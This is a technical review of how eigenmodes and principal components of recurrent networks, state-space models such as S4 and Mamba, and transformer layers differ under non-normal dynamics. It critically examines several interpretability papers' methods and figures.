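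Across five tasks, large initial output weights consistently gave oblique networks and small ones gave aligned networks. Training changed the size of the weights too little to remove the initial difference. Standard software starts with large output weights, so networks trained with noise and default settings tend to be oblique. Without noise, large output weights lead to other, unstable solutions, such as a tiny oscillation or a slight adjustment of chaotic activity present before training.

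Schuessler and colleagues also perturbed both kinds of network, pushing the state by the same amount along either the first PC or the output weights. Pushing along the PC permanently shifted the timing of the rhythm in both networks, but pushing along the output weights did so only in the aligned one. In the oblique network, the same push along the output weights made the output jump briefly to about 80 times its normal amplitude and then return to its original rhythm, because the activity that sustains the rhythm lies along other directions.

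Large output weights would also amplify noise, and training counteracts this with negative feedback along the output direction. Suppose that this direction is an eigenmode of the connectivity with eigenvalue $\lambda$, and that noise alone would give an unconnected unit a variance of $\sigma^2$. In continuous time with a leak, the variance along the mode is then

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{1-\lambda},$$

so $\lambda = -3$ reduces the noise to a quarter. Schuessler and colleagues show analytically that training a linear network with large output weights makes $\lambda$ increasingly negative, though a fully oblique solution also requires nonlinear activity that sustains itself. The mode that protects the output decays quickly and carries little variance. Ranking modes by slowness or PCs by variance would put it near the bottom of either list.

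Oblique networks differed more from one another than aligned ones did, which seems reasonable because the task constrains only a small part of an oblique network's activity. A mechanism seen in one oblique network's leading PCs may therefore not appear in another's. The sentiment classifiers look aligned because their readout ran along the line of fixed points. But Maheswaranathan and colleagues report this from a plot in the PC plane, which doesn't show any part of the readout outside that plane. A simple check is to compare the number of PCs needed to reproduce 90% of the output with the number needed to capture 90% of the variance.

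In recordings from monkeys, the contrast was weaker. When the animals moved their arms, reproducing the movement took 40% to 80% as many PCs as reproducing the neural activity. When they controlled a cursor through electrodes in the brain, reproducing the cursor movement took only 3% to 6% as many in the two largest datasets. That difference is in the expected direction, but at least some of it arises because the experimenters had usually chosen output weights for the cursor that lay in the leading PCs.

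### Networks that learn to be non-normal

Machine learning researchers began studying non-normality because of a different problem. Training a recurrent network involves multiplying many Jacobians together, and the product tends to explode or vanish. One remedy is to keep the recurrent matrix orthogonal, so it never changes the length of a vector. But orthogonal matrices are normal, so a linear network with such a matrix can't produce transient growth.

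Kerg, Goyette and colleagues (2019), in *Non-normal Recurrent Neural Network (nnRNN)*, relaxed this by building the matrix directly in Schur form, $P(\Lambda + T)P^\top$. Training adjusts the orthogonal patterns in $P$, the rotation blocks in $\Lambda$, and the feedforward links in $T$ separately, and a penalty keeps the eigenvalues close to modulus 1. The price is that gradients can grow again, but only slowly. In the simplest case,

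$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & c \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}^{t} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & tc \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

which grows in proportion to $t$ and not exponentially. With more units the growth is a higher power of $t$.

Kerg and colleagues tested the non-normal network on copying a short sequence after a delay of 200 steps, a task orthogonal networks already do very well. The non-normal network matched them, and $T$ remained practically zero. Because $T$ started at zero and training mildly penalised any increase, this shows only that copying doesn't need non-normality. When the network was trained to predict the next character of English text, $T$ developed a lot of structure, including a chain of links from each pattern to the next. The average modulus of the eigenvalues was 0.958, which corresponds to a time constant of about 23 characters. With 1,024 units and training sequences of 300 characters,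 the non-normal network needed 1.49 bits per character and the best orthogonal network 1.55. The non-normal network has more parameters for the same number of units, and with equal numbers of parameters the gap fell to 0.03 bits. An LSTM did better than both, at 1.37 bits per character.

In *Improved memory in recurrent neural networks with sequential non-normal dynamics*, Orhan and Pitkow (2019) started ordinary networks as feedforward chains and then trained every weight. They chose chains because a chain preserves a signal against noise better than any normal network can. The chains helped most on a copying task with sequences of 500 steps, where 46 of the 462 runs that started as chains succeeded, compared with none of the 594 that started from scaled identity matrices and none of the 594 that started from scaled orthogonal ones. In language modelling the improvement was small, from 1.312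 to 1.308 bits per character on one benchmark, and on another the plain chain did worse than the identity.

The copying results seem to contradict each other, since orthogonal networks solved the task easily in one paper and never in the other. The delays differed, but the nonlinearity is the more likely reason. Kerg and colleagues used one that acts as the identity at the start of training, which they call critical for copying. Orhan and Pitkow used one that distorts the signal at every step. In an orthogonal network, repeated distortion mixes inputs from different times, while a chain keeps them in separate units. Whether non-normality helps memory therefore depends on both the task and what else degrades the signal.

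Orhan and Pitkow also examined networks that started orthogonal. After training, Henrici's departure from normality averaged 2.74 for 100 units on an addition task and 2.72 for 25 units on classifying images one pixel at a time. Some increase is inevitable, because almost any change to an orthogonal matrix makes it non-normal. The pattern of connections is better evidence. They sent a pulse into each network, ordered the units by when their activity peaked, and found that connections from earlier to later units were stronger on average than those in the other direction, so training had created something like a chain. In LSTMs, a chain appeared only in the part that proposes new content, and starting the whole LSTM as a chain brought no clear gain.

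### State-space models and the HiPPO matrix

For the networks so far, eigenmodes describe only a linear approximation near some state. *State-space models* are deep networks in which the recurrence inside each layer is linear and the nonlinearities come between layers, so in the earlier ones the eigenmodes of each recurrence are exact. The first to do well on very long sequences was S4, which Albert Gu, Karan Goel and Christopher Ré introduced in 2021. Its recurrence starts from the *HiPPO* matrix, which makes the state store a polynomial approximation of the past input. With $n$ and $k$ running from 0 to $N-1$, its entries are

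$$A_{nk} = \begin{cases} -\sqrt{(2n+1)(2k+1)} & n > k \\ -(n+1) & n = k \\ 0 & n < k, \end{cases}$$

and the input enters through the vector with entries $b_n = \sqrt{2n+1}$.

The matrix is triangular, so its eigenvalues are $-1, -2, \dots, -N$, and every mode is a plain decay. But after a pulse of input, state $n$ follows

$$x_n(t) = \sqrt{2n+1}\;e^{-t}\,P_n(2e^{-t}-1),$$

where $P_n$ is the Legendre polynomial of degree $n$, which stays between $-1$ and $1$. Writing this as a sum of the modes $e^{-t}, e^{-2t}, \dots$ takes enormous coefficients that almost cancel. For $n = 10$, the largest coefficient of the polynomial is already above two million. For $N = 64$, a typical size, the product $\|r_a\|\,\|\ell_a\|$ reaches about $10^{46}$ for the worst mode. It is 5.1 in the two-unit example. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so converting the state to eigenmode amounts would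 leave only rounding error.

S4 avoids this by splitting the matrix. Let $p = b/\sqrt2$. Then $A + pp^\top$ has $-\tfrac12$ everywhere on the diagonal, and its other entries change sign when one swaps $n$ and $k$. For $N = 2$,

$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ -\sqrt3 & -2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -\tfrac12 & \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} \\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} & -\tfrac12 \end{pmatrix} - pp^\top.$$

The first matrix on the right is normal, so its (complex) eigenvectors are orthogonal and changing to them is numerically safe. The rank-one term needs separate treatment. To train efficiently, S4 has to compute $(zI - A)^{-1}$ for many numbers $z$. With $M = zI - (A + pp^\top)$, which is diagonal in the new axes, a standard identity gives

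$$(zI-A)^{-1} = M^{-1} - \frac{M^{-1}p\,p^\top M^{-1}}{1 + p^\top M^{-1}p}.$$

PCA works much better than eigendecomposition on the HiPPO matrix, whose eigenmodes can't be computed reliably. Under white-noise input, the covariance has $\tfrac12$ on the diagonal, $(n+1)/\bigl(2\sqrt{(2n+1)(2n+3)}\bigr)$ next to it, and zeros elsewhere. The PC variances are spread between 0 and 1, and for $N = 64$ the participation ratio is 43. A PC with variance $v$ mostly holds the input from around $-\ln v$ time units ago, so each PC can be interpreted individually as roughly a delay. With real input, which is correlated over time, the PCs would be different.

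### Diagonal transitions

In 2022, Ankit Gupta, Gu and Jonathan Berant found that models with a purely diagonal recurrence could perform about as well as S4. One version drops $pp^\top$ and keeps the normal part, which changes the eigenvalues substantially. For $N = 2$ they change from $-1$ and $-2$ to $-0.5 \pm 0.87i$. For any $N$, the original modes decay at different rates without oscillating, while the new modes all decay at the same rate and almost all of them oscillate.

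This works because the rank-one term feeds $-\tfrac12\,b^\top x$ back in through the input vector $b$. After a pulse, $b^\top x$ is a burst whose total size is exactly 1 and which gets shorter as $N$ grows. For large $N$, the feedback therefore cancels half of the original pulse, and dropping the rank-one term and halving the input weights gives nearly the same response. So two systems with completely different eigenmodes can store the input in almost the same way, and finding oscillating modes in a trained model of this kind doesn't show that the model is tracking anything periodic.

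Diagonal form is convenient for an interpreter because each coordinate of the state is an eigenmode with a known timescale, and no coordinate influences another. But the non-normality of the original system hasn't gone away. It is in the input and output weights. If input enters coordinate $a$ with weight $b_a$ and leaves with weight $c_a$, the response after $k$ steps is

$$\sum_a c_a b_a\,\lambda_a^k.$$

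In the two-unit example, with input to unit 2 and output from unit 1, the products $c_ab_a$ are the 5 and $-5$ that nearly cancelled in the transient. Doubling $b_a$ and halving $c_a$ doesn't change what the layer does, so the size of the activity in a single coordinate means very little, and modes should be compared by their products $c_ab_a$.

PCA doesn't recover these coordinates either, even though a diagonal matrix is normal. The same input drives all the modes of a channel, so the increments it adds to them are perfectly correlated. With white-noise input and positive $b_a$, two modes with eigenvalues 0.99 and 0.98 have a correlation of 0.94. The first PC would mix the two.

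### When the transition depends on the input

Mamba, which Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, keeps the diagonal form but lets every token change the decay. In each channel, coordinate $a$ of the state shrinks at step $t$ by the factor

$$e^{-\alpha_a\Delta_t},$$

where training fixes $\alpha_a > 0$ and the network computes $\Delta_t$ from the current input. For $\alpha_a = 1$, a token with $\Delta_t = 0.01$ leaves 99% of the stored value, and one with $\Delta_t = 3$ leaves 5%. The same coordinate can hold information across a hundred tokens or lose it at the next one, so it has no single time constant. The input and output weights depend on the token too.

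The axes still stay the same from token to token, and so do the relative decay rates of coordinates within a channel, because they share $\Delta_t$. The matrices for different tokens are all diagonal in these axes, so the total decay over a passage is the product of the individual factors, and activity can't grow without new input.

Without shared axes, the eigenvalues of each matrix would not be enough to determine whether the network is stable. Suppose one kind of token applied the two-unit matrix and another applied its transpose, in which unit 1 drives unit 2. Both matrices have eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5, so all activity would decay if either kind of token were repeated, but alternating between them would multiply some states by 5.02 every two steps. Fixed-point analysis usually avoids this problem by holding the input constant, as in the sine-wave network, but the input changes often in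 text.

Mamba's successor, Mamba-2, gives all the state coordinates in a head (a group of channels) the same decay factor. Every direction is then an eigenmode, so the eigenvectors no longer distinguish any part of the state. Directions differ instead in which tokens write to them and which tokens read from them.

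## Transformers treated as dynamics over depth

Mamba's recurrence runs along the text, one step per token. A transformer has no such recurrence, but each layer updates the same vector, and some researchers now treat these updates as time steps. This lets them look for a transformer's eigenmodes as well as its principal components.

### Depth as time

A transformer keeps one vector per token position, the *residual stream*, which every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer first applies attention, which collects information from other positions, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Let $x_\ell$ be the residual stream at one position as it enters layer $\ell$, and let $u_\ell$ be what attention adds there. Then

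$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + u_\ell + m_\ell(x_\ell + u_\ell),$$

where $m_\ell$ is the MLP together with the normalisation in front of it. Dhor and Chen treat $x$ as the state and the attention writes $u$ as inputs from outside. For small changes to the state, the Jacobian $J_\ell$ of layer $\ell$ takes the place of $A$.

The main weakness of this picture is that each layer has its own weights and so its own matrix $J_\ell$. A small change $\delta$ before the first of $L$ layers becomes $J_L \cdots J_2J_1\delta$ after the last. If all the layers had the same eigenvectors, an eigenmode would remain an eigenmode and its eigenvalues would multiply. Otherwise, an eigenmode of one layer is generally a mixture of the next layer's eigenmodes.

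Suppose that the first layer applies the matrix of the two-unit example and the second applies that of the symmetric network. Both have eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5, but together they give

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 2 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.63 & 1.5 \\ 0.18 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose eigenvalues are 1.21 and 0.17. Activity in unit 1 alone, the slow eigenmode of the first layer, leaves the second as $(0.63, 0.18)$, which is not an eigenmode of either layer. Even the eigenvalues of the product matter little, because a transformer runs through its layers only once per token. The singular vectors of the product determine which changes grow most. Here the largest gain is 1.80, for a push that lies mostly in unit 2.

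Transformers also have few layers compared with the timescales of slow modes. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, while a mode with an eigenvalue of 0.99 has a time constant of about 100 layers.

### The Jacobians of trained layers

In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Jesseba Fernando and Grigori Guitchounts studied the Jacobian of every layer in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. For each layer, they computed an exact Jacobian at the residual stream of the last token in each of 1,000 Wikipedia passages, averaged these Jacobians, and reported the eigenvalues of the average. They also analysed the randomly initialised OLMo model, which shows what the architecture contributes before training.

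About 98% of the eigenvalues were complex, which they interpret as trained transformers routing information through rotations at every depth. But a random $n \times n$ real matrix with independent Gaussian entries has only about $\sqrt{2n/\pi}$ real eigenvalues on average. For $n = 4{,}096$, the width of Llama's residual stream, that is about 51, so about 98.8% of the random matrix's eigenvalues would be complex.

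Their results on non-normality are more informative. They compared the 64 input directions that a layer amplifies most with the 64 output directions those inputs map to. *Self-alignment* is the overlap between these two subspaces. It is 1 if they coincide, as they do for a normal matrix, and about 0.016 for random subspaces of Llama's residual stream. (The two-unit example has a self-alignment of 0.33, using one direction instead of 64.) In Llama, self-alignment rose from 0.04 at layer 2 to 0.70 at layer 29. Over the same layers, Henrici's departure from normality, divided by $\|J\|_F$, fell from 0.91 to 0.47. The high early departure conflicts with Fernando and Guitchounts's description of the early layers as near-pure rotators, because a pure rotation is normal and has a departure of zero.

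Nearly all of this change with depth comes from the skip connection, which carries the residual stream past a layer unaltered. The skip connection contributes the identity in $J = I + R$, and $R$ is the layer's own contribution. Adding the identity shifts every eigenvalue by 1 but leaves the eigenvectors and everything above the diagonal in the Schur form unchanged, so the departure from normality changes only through its denominator, $\|J\|_F$. Fernando and Guitchounts found that $\|R\|_F/\|J\|_F$ fell from 0.963 to 0.518 with depth. Dividing the two departures by these ratios gives the non-normality of $R$ relative to its own size, about 0.94 in the early layers and 0.91 in the late ones.

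So the layers' own computations are almost equally non-normal at every depth, but the late ones change the residual stream less. Fernando and Guitchounts reach a similar conclusion from the self-alignment of $R$, which stayed below about 0.20 throughout. Because $J$ and $R$ have the same eigenvectors, a late layer that looks nearly symmetric can have eigenmodes as skewed as an early layer's.

Training increases non-normality. In the middle layers of OLMo, average self-alignment fell from 0.95 at initialisation to 0.65 at the end of pretraining, and in the late layers it fell from 0.98 to 0.86.

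### From single layers to the whole stack

Fernando and Guitchounts tested whether consecutive layers work together by measuring how much the leading output directions of one layer overlap with the leading input directions of the next. The overlap was at or below chance in Llama and Gemma, and twice chance, at 0.032, in trained OLMo. So the directions a layer writes to most strongly are not the ones the next layer is most sensitive to. Earlier work by Murdock Aubry and colleagues had removed the skip connection and found singular vectors aligning across layers in more than 30 models. When Fernando and Guitchounts removed it too, the overlap rose to 3.8 times chance in OLMo but only 1.2 times in Llama, so coordination seems to vary between models.

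They then multiplied the averaged Jacobians together and measured the *effective rank* of the product. If $p_i$ is the squared $i$-th singular value as a share of the total, this is

$$\exp\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Bigr),$$

which equals $n$ if $n$ directions have equal gains and the rest have none. For all 32 layers of Llama it was 6.7, from which they conclude that only about seven of 4,096 input directions survive to the end. But effective rank measures how unequal the gains are, and says nothing about whether the small ones are near zero. A map that multiplies one direction by 1,000 and leaves the other 4,095 untouched has an effective rank of 1.06 and loses nothing.

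In OLMo, the effective rank of the full product fell from 326 at initialisation to about 42 after training. This is a factor of about eight, though Fernando and Guitchounts describe it as two orders of magnitude. The true factor could be larger, because they kept only 512 singular values, which limits the effective rank they could measure at initialisation.

Their most interesting experiment separates the effect of the eigenvalues from that of the non-normal part. They wrote each averaged Jacobian in Schur form, deleted everything above the diagonal, and multiplied the altered layers together. This raised Llama's effective rank from 7.1 to 45.4, while doubling the part above the diagonal lowered it to 2.5. The other two models behaved similarly. Replacing the part above the diagonal with random numbers of the same overall size raised Llama's effective rank to 216, so that part's particular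 structure matters. Their conclusion that the bottleneck is a property of the non-normal part and not of the eigenvalues goes too far. With the non-normal part deleted, every layer is normal, yet the effective rank is still only 45 out of 4,096. Unequal eigenvalues, combined with axes that differ between layers, are enough to produce most of the bottleneck.

Two features of the design limit what these Jacobians represent. Fernando and Guitchounts ran each layer on the last token alone, so the layer could attend only to that token, whereas in normal use it would spread its attention over the whole passage. They also averaged the Jacobians before computing eigenvalues, and an average of matrices can behave unlike any of the matrices in it. For example, the average of a 90-degree rotation to the left and one to the right is the zero matrix.

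### A Koopman fit to the residual stream

A Jacobian describes a layer near one state. Dhor and Chen instead fitted one linear model per layer to many states at once, after adding nonlinear functions of the state as extra coordinates. A small example shows why this can work. Suppose that

$$x_1' = 0.9\,x_1, \qquad x_2' = 0.5\,x_2 + x_1^2,$$

where the prime marks the next step. This is not linear in $x_1$ and $x_2$. But $x_1^2$ gets multiplied by 0.81 at each step, so if we count it as a third coordinate, all three evolve linearly, with eigenvalues 0.9, 0.5 and 0.81. The list of functions is *closed*, in the sense that the next value of each is a linear combination of the present values. If we left out $x_1^2$, a linear fit could only be approximate, and its eigenvalues would depend on the data.

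For a transformer, nobody knows a short closed list. Dhor and Chen used the leading principal components of the residual stream, plus random Fourier features, which are cosines of random projections of the state. With $\Psi(x)$ for the vector of all these functions, their model is

$$\Psi(x_{\ell+1}) \approx A\,\Psi(x_\ell) + B\,u_\ell.$$

They estimated $A$ and $B$ by least squares from Wikipedia text run through GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B-Base. Most fits used 32 functions, and they reduced the attention writes to their 64 leading PCs, because a full fit to Qwen would have had only about 1.5 samples per parameter. The eigenvectors of $A$ are their *Koopman modes*. They fitted a second linear map to turn each mode back into a direction in the residual stream.

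The paper's main theorem is that, if the list is closed, the eigenvalues of $A$ don't depend on how one combines or scales the functions in it, and one can recover them from enough data. In the middle layers, the fits' error was 30% of the size of the next state in GPT-2, 18% in Gemma and 15% in Qwen, so the lists were not closed, and the resulting bias doesn't shrink with more data. The eigenvalues also depend on which functions are in the list, so they are arguably not a property of the model alone.

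Dhor and Chen tested this with the small model Pythia-160M and two copies that differed from it only in their random seed. If the eigenvalues characterise a model's computation, copies trained on the same data in the same order should have similar eigenvalues. By their criterion, all nine comparisons between copies showed a difference, as did all 36 comparisons between different kinds of model. The copies' eigenvalues still tended to be closer to each other than those of unrelated models, so the eigenvalues carry some information about architecture.

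They also tested whether one matrix could serve for all layers. On new data, a single pooled matrix for GPT-2 had an error of 0.433, compared with 0.263 for separate matrices. The pooled error is 65% higher, and the 39% penalty they report is actually how much separate matrices reduce the error. The pooled error is 28% higher in Gemma and 19% higher in Qwen. The eigenvalues of adjacent layers also differed by 3 to 12 times the sampling error. The depth modes therefore have to be interpreted separately for each layer.

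### Attention as an outside input

Attention computes its write from the same residual stream, so it isn't really an outside input. Let the part of $u$ that is linearly predictable from the state be $C\Psi(x)$. Substituting this into the model gives a different matrix,

$$A_{\text{total}} = A + BC.$$

$A$ describes how the state would evolve if the attention write stayed fixed, and $A_{\text{total}}$ includes how attention usually responds to the state. Both descriptions are legitimate, but Dhor and Chen found that their eigenvalues differed by 5 to 9 times the sampling error. The state explained only 8% to 22% of the variance in attention writes, but the most predictable direction had a correlation of 0.82 with the state in GPT-2, 0.96 in Gemma and 0.95 in Qwen. They report both versions and consider the choice between them the sharpest open question in their framework.

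They offer one result as a sign that the fit captures real dynamics. The norm of the residual stream grows with depth, and after they added $\log\|x\|$ to the list of functions, the largest eigenvalue came close to the factor by which the norm grows per layer: 1.137 compared with 1.111 in GPT-2, 1.107 with 1.077 in Gemma, and 1.291 with 1.326 in Qwen. The agreement is less impressive when growth is compared as a percentage, for example 13.7% with 11.1% in GPT-2. The added function also doesn't explain the match. If the norm is multiplied by $g$ at each layer, its logarithm increases by the constant $\ln g$, which is linear evolution with an eigenvalue of 1, not $g$. The match may reflect growth in the other coordinates.

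### How reproducible the modes are

The true $A$ of a trained transformer is unknown, so Dhor and Chen split their data into two halves, fitted a matrix to each, and paired the eigenvalues of the two matrices so that the largest difference within any pair was as small as possible. The theorem predicts that this difference falls as $M^{-1/2}$, where $M$ is the number of samples. The table shows the exponents they measured and two sets of eigenvector condition numbers from the same paper.

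| Model | Exponent (theory: −0.5) | Condition number in the main text | Condition number in the convergence fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | −0.286 | 78.7 | 236.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | −0.329 | 38.2 | 130.0 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | −0.506 | 494.7 | 53.2 |

The difference between halves fell with more data in every model, but only Qwen matched the prediction. With an exponent of −0.286, halving the error takes about 11 times as much data, rather than the predicted four. Even in Qwen, the exponent for the median eigenvalue was −0.338. The exponent also depended heavily on the list of functions. For GPT-2, it was −0.504 with 8 functions and −0.239 with 128.

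Dhor and Chen ruled out several explanations for the slow convergence, including correlations within documents and extreme activation values. They attribute it to having too few samples relative to a threshold that rises with the condition number and the number of functions. Nearly merged eigenvalues may be the underlying cause. In the two-unit example, an error $e$ moves the eigenvalues to $0.7 \pm \sqrt{0.04 + 2e}$. If the eigenvalues were almost equal, the 0.04 would be almost zero, and the eigenvalues would move in proportion to $\sqrt e$. When $e$ falls as $M^{-1/2}$, the error in the eigenvalues would then fall only as $M^{-1/4}$, which is close to what Dhor and Chen measured in GPT-2. The smallest gaps between eigenvalues in their fits were about 0.003, while the halves typically disagreed by 0.007 or more at 100,000 samples.

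The two columns of condition numbers are hard to reconcile. They rank the models differently, and for Qwen the paper gives both 494.7 and 53.2 for a fit with 32 functions at the middle layer. Both values are far above 1, so the conclusion that $A$ is non-normal doesn't depend on which is right. But noise alone can make a fitted matrix non-normal when its eigenvalues are closer together than the sampling error, so the exact values deserve little weight.

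### Ablation on the indirect-object task

Dhor and Chen compared modes with PCs on a known behaviour, *indirect-object identification*. The model should complete a sentence such as "When Anna and Tom left the office, Tom gave the keys to" with "Anna". They measured the *logit difference*, which is the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. GPT-2 small suits this test because earlier research has identified the attention heads responsible for the behaviour.

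They removed directions from the residual stream at layer 9 on 4,096 such prompts, where the logit difference averaged 3.23. When removing modes, they chose the ones that contributed most to the logit difference.

| Directions removed | Loss of logit difference, PCs | Loss of logit difference, modes |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60% | 25% |
| 32 | 67% | 41% |

Random directions never removed more than 7%, so the modes do contain something relevant to the task, but PCs were still clearly better. Since a removed direction can return in later layers, Dhor and Chen also removed directions at every layer from the ninth on, and PCs again did better.

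The comparison disadvantages the modes in two ways, though. First, the map from modes back to the residual stream had a typical error of 23%, while PCs need no such map. Second, eight PCs contain more of the activity than any other eight directions, so removing them also disturbs the model more. Matching the amount of activity removed would show how much of the PCs' lead comes from this difference.

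The modes also failed to identify the known attention heads. Dhor and Chen measured what fraction of the space each group of heads writes to lies within a chosen set of modes. For the heads that copy the right name to the output, 96 of the 128 modes covered only 0.26 of that space. The same number of random directions would cover 0.125 (96 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions).

The selected modes were not stable, which is the most damaging result for a mode-by-mode interpretation. When Dhor and Chen repeated the fit on different samples of text, the spaces spanned by the 16 most important modes had a median agreement of only 0.29. They give no comparable figure for PCs. An explanation based on particular modes would therefore change substantially with the sample, even though the eigenvalues as a group become more reproducible with more data.

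Something similar happened when they trained sparse autoencoders on GPT-2 with an extra penalty that pushed the dictionary towards being closed. The penalty reduced the disagreement between eigenvalues from separate halves of the data by 41%. But features from different random seeds became less alike, and their average best-match similarity fell from 0.53 to 0.43.

### Prediction across layers

PCs describe the current layer's activity as well as any directions can, but Dhor and Chen suspected that modes might better describe what later layers will receive. They predicted the residual stream $k$ layers ahead from the current stream's components along $j$ PCs or modes, with $j$ from 8 to 64. They scaled the error so that 0 is the lowest possible error using $j$ directions and 1 is the error using random directions.

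On this scale, the PCs led by 0.48 one layer ahead and by 0.12 nine layers ahead. The lead shrank steadily from every starting layer but never reversed. Dhor and Chen interpret this to mean that PCs describe how a layer stores information, while the modes have more to do with what gets carried forward.

The evidence for that is thin. PCs are optimal when the target is the current layer, so their lead over almost any other set of directions should shrink as the target moves further away. A third set of directions, neither PCs nor eigenvectors, would be a useful control. The result also depends on whether the state is projected onto left or right eigenvectors. Far enough ahead, only the slow mode of the two-unit example survives, and the best single number to record is its amount, $\ell_1^\top x$. The first PC and the mode's own direction, $r_1$, each capture 77% of the variance in that amount,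 so projecting onto $r_1$ has no advantage. Dhor and Chen define a mode's direction in the residual stream through its right eigenvector. If they used the same directions for prediction, they didn't test the left eigenvectors, which should predict well.

### What the alignment theorem explains

Dhor and Chen present these results as a consequence of the theorem that PCs can't all be eigenmodes of a non-normal matrix. Their version of the theorem assumes a stationary covariance, which requires every mode to decay and the same matrix to apply for many steps. It also assumes that inputs are independent from step to step. Transformers meet none of these conditions. The norm of the residual stream grew to 4.3 times its initial value over the analysed layers of GPT-2, the matrix changes at every layer, and attention outputs depend on the state.

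The conclusion itself still holds, because the proof requires only that PCs be orthogonal. But it has little bearing on the experiment. Dhor and Chen whitened their functions before fitting $A$, so $\Psi$ has no particular PCs to compare with the modes. The PCs in the ablation test came from raw activations, whereas the condition numbers describe $A$ in the whitened coordinates.

Condition numbers also don't show how far the PCs lie from the modes, because nearly equal eigenvalues can raise the condition number as much as strong coupling does. Dhor and Chen argue that the mismatch in these fits is already close to 90 degrees, but they base this on a two-dimensional family with strong coupling. A two-unit network with eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.897 and a coupling of only 0.118 has a condition number of 78.7, the same as the figure for GPT-2, yet with equal independent noise its PCs lie 28 and 60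 degrees from the nearest mode.

A difference between two sets of directions doesn't imply that either is more useful. The theorem would still hold if removing eight modes had destroyed the behaviour and removing eight PCs had done nothing. Dhor and Chen acknowledge this, but they also write that the modes fail to isolate the circuit in exactly the way a non-normal system must, even though the theorem doesn't imply that the modes have to fail.

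### A small linear model of GPT-2-large

A small linear model can describe depth dynamics well even without shared eigenmodes. In *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026) built a 32-dimensional linear model of GPT-2-large, whose residual stream has 1,280 dimensions. They added a vector to the residual stream at one layer at a time and measured how much the final output shifted. The linear model reproduced how this shift varied across layers almost perfectly in tasks that included detecting toxicity, irony, hate speech and sentiment. With the number of dimensions fixed, the agreement improved with each larger GPT-2 model.

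This claim is about behaviour within a given context and doesn't imply that one linear model covers all text. The agreement is also weaker evidence about internal structure than it might seem. For one injected direction and one output, the profile is a single number per layer, and a one-dimensional model with a freely chosen gain at each layer could match it exactly. The agreement is more convincing the more directions and outputs one small model fits at once.

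A good fit to responses also doesn't establish which directions are the right units. A reduced model can predict outputs well without keeping any eigenmode or its time constant, as in the two-unit example of balanced truncation. That may not matter for steering a model. Nettasinghe and Joseph used their small model to plan interventions spread over several layers, and when they applied them to the full GPT-2-large, the interventions needed less energy than standard schedules. This practical success of linear depth dynamics doesn't depend on the basis used to write them.

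### Predicting failed training runs

Eigenvalues can also be useful without anyone interpreting the modes. In *Residual Koopman Spectral Profiling for Predicting and Preventing Transformer Training Instability*, Bum Jun Kim and colleagues use them to predict which training runs will fail. They pass a batch of data through an untrained transformer and fit a matrix to each layer by dynamic mode decomposition, in whitened coordinates. Each fit uses pairs of states from many inputs at the same layer rather than from one long trajectory, which suits a system whose matrix changes at every layer. They compute the *near-unit mass*, the fraction of eigenvalues with a modulus between 0.90 and 1.05.

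A higher near-unit mass predicted a higher risk that training would diverge, defined as the loss exceeding 50 or the gradient norm exceeding 500. The AUROC was 0.995, so a randomly chosen failed run had a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one 99.5% of the time. Another experiment added a training penalty that discourages eigenvalues above 1.05 and keeps the near-unit mass moderate. At high learning rates without normalisation layers, this penalty reduced the share of failed runs from 66.7% to 12.5%.

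They explain this by saying that modes with eigenvalues near 1 hardly damp disturbances. For a normal matrix, the average squared gain over all unit-length states is the average of $|\lambda|^2$, so having many eigenvalues near 1 implies weak damping. But in general, the average squared gain of an $n \times n$ matrix is $\|A\|_F^2/n$. For the two-unit example this is 2.53, while the average squared eigenvalue is 0.53. Kim and colleagues know about this difference and also track the eigenvector condition number.

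The score should also be misleading for some networks. In ReZero, a method for training without normalisation, every layer starts as the identity. All the eigenvalues are then exactly 1 and the near-unit mass takes its highest possible value, although the method is designed to make training stable. The very high AUROC came from runs that varied in normalisation, task and architecture. Some of it may reflect how well the score separates these designs, so accuracy within a single design would be a better guide for someone who has already chosen one.

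## Eigenvalues and singular vectors of transformer weights

The depth matrices above were fits or averages, so their eigenvalues depended partly on the text used to compute them. Anyone with the model can read a single weight matrix exactly, so its eigenvalues don't have this uncertainty. A transformer applies the matrix once per token and passes the result to a different operation, so there is no trajectory and the eigenvalues don't define time constants. They can still indicate whether the matrix's output resembles its input.

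### The copying score

Some of an attention head's weights determine which earlier tokens it takes information from, and the rest determine what it moves. The second group is called the *output-value (OV) circuit*. Nelson Elhage and colleagues analysed it in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, published on the Transformer Circuits Thread in 2021. In a model with one attention layer and no MLPs, a head's contribution to the prediction passes through the matrix

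$$M = W_U W_O W_V W_E.$$

In the product $M = W_U W_O W_V W_E$, $W_E$ turns a token into a vector, $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the attention head's weights, and $W_U$ turns the result into a logit for every token. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is how much attending to token $j$ raises the logit of token $i$. With 50,000 tokens, $M$ has 2.5 billion entries, so it needs to be summarized.

A head copies if attending to a token makes that same token more likely. The rows and columns of $M$ refer to the same tokens, so it makes sense to look for eigenvectors. An eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue is a weighted set of tokens that raise one another's logits, such as plural words. It usually has entries of both signs, in which case it contrasts two sets, for example singular and plural. The copying score summarises all the eigenvalues:

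$$\frac{\sum_a\lambda_a}{\sum_a|\lambda_a|}.$$

This measure is 1 if every nonzero eigenvalue is positive, $-1$ if every one is negative, and close to 0 for a large random matrix, whose eigenvalues scatter evenly around zero. It also takes little computation, because the nonzero eigenvalues of a product don't change when a factor moves from the front to the back. So $W_VW_EW_UW_O$ has the same nonzero eigenvalues as $M$, but is only as wide as the head, often 64 or 128.

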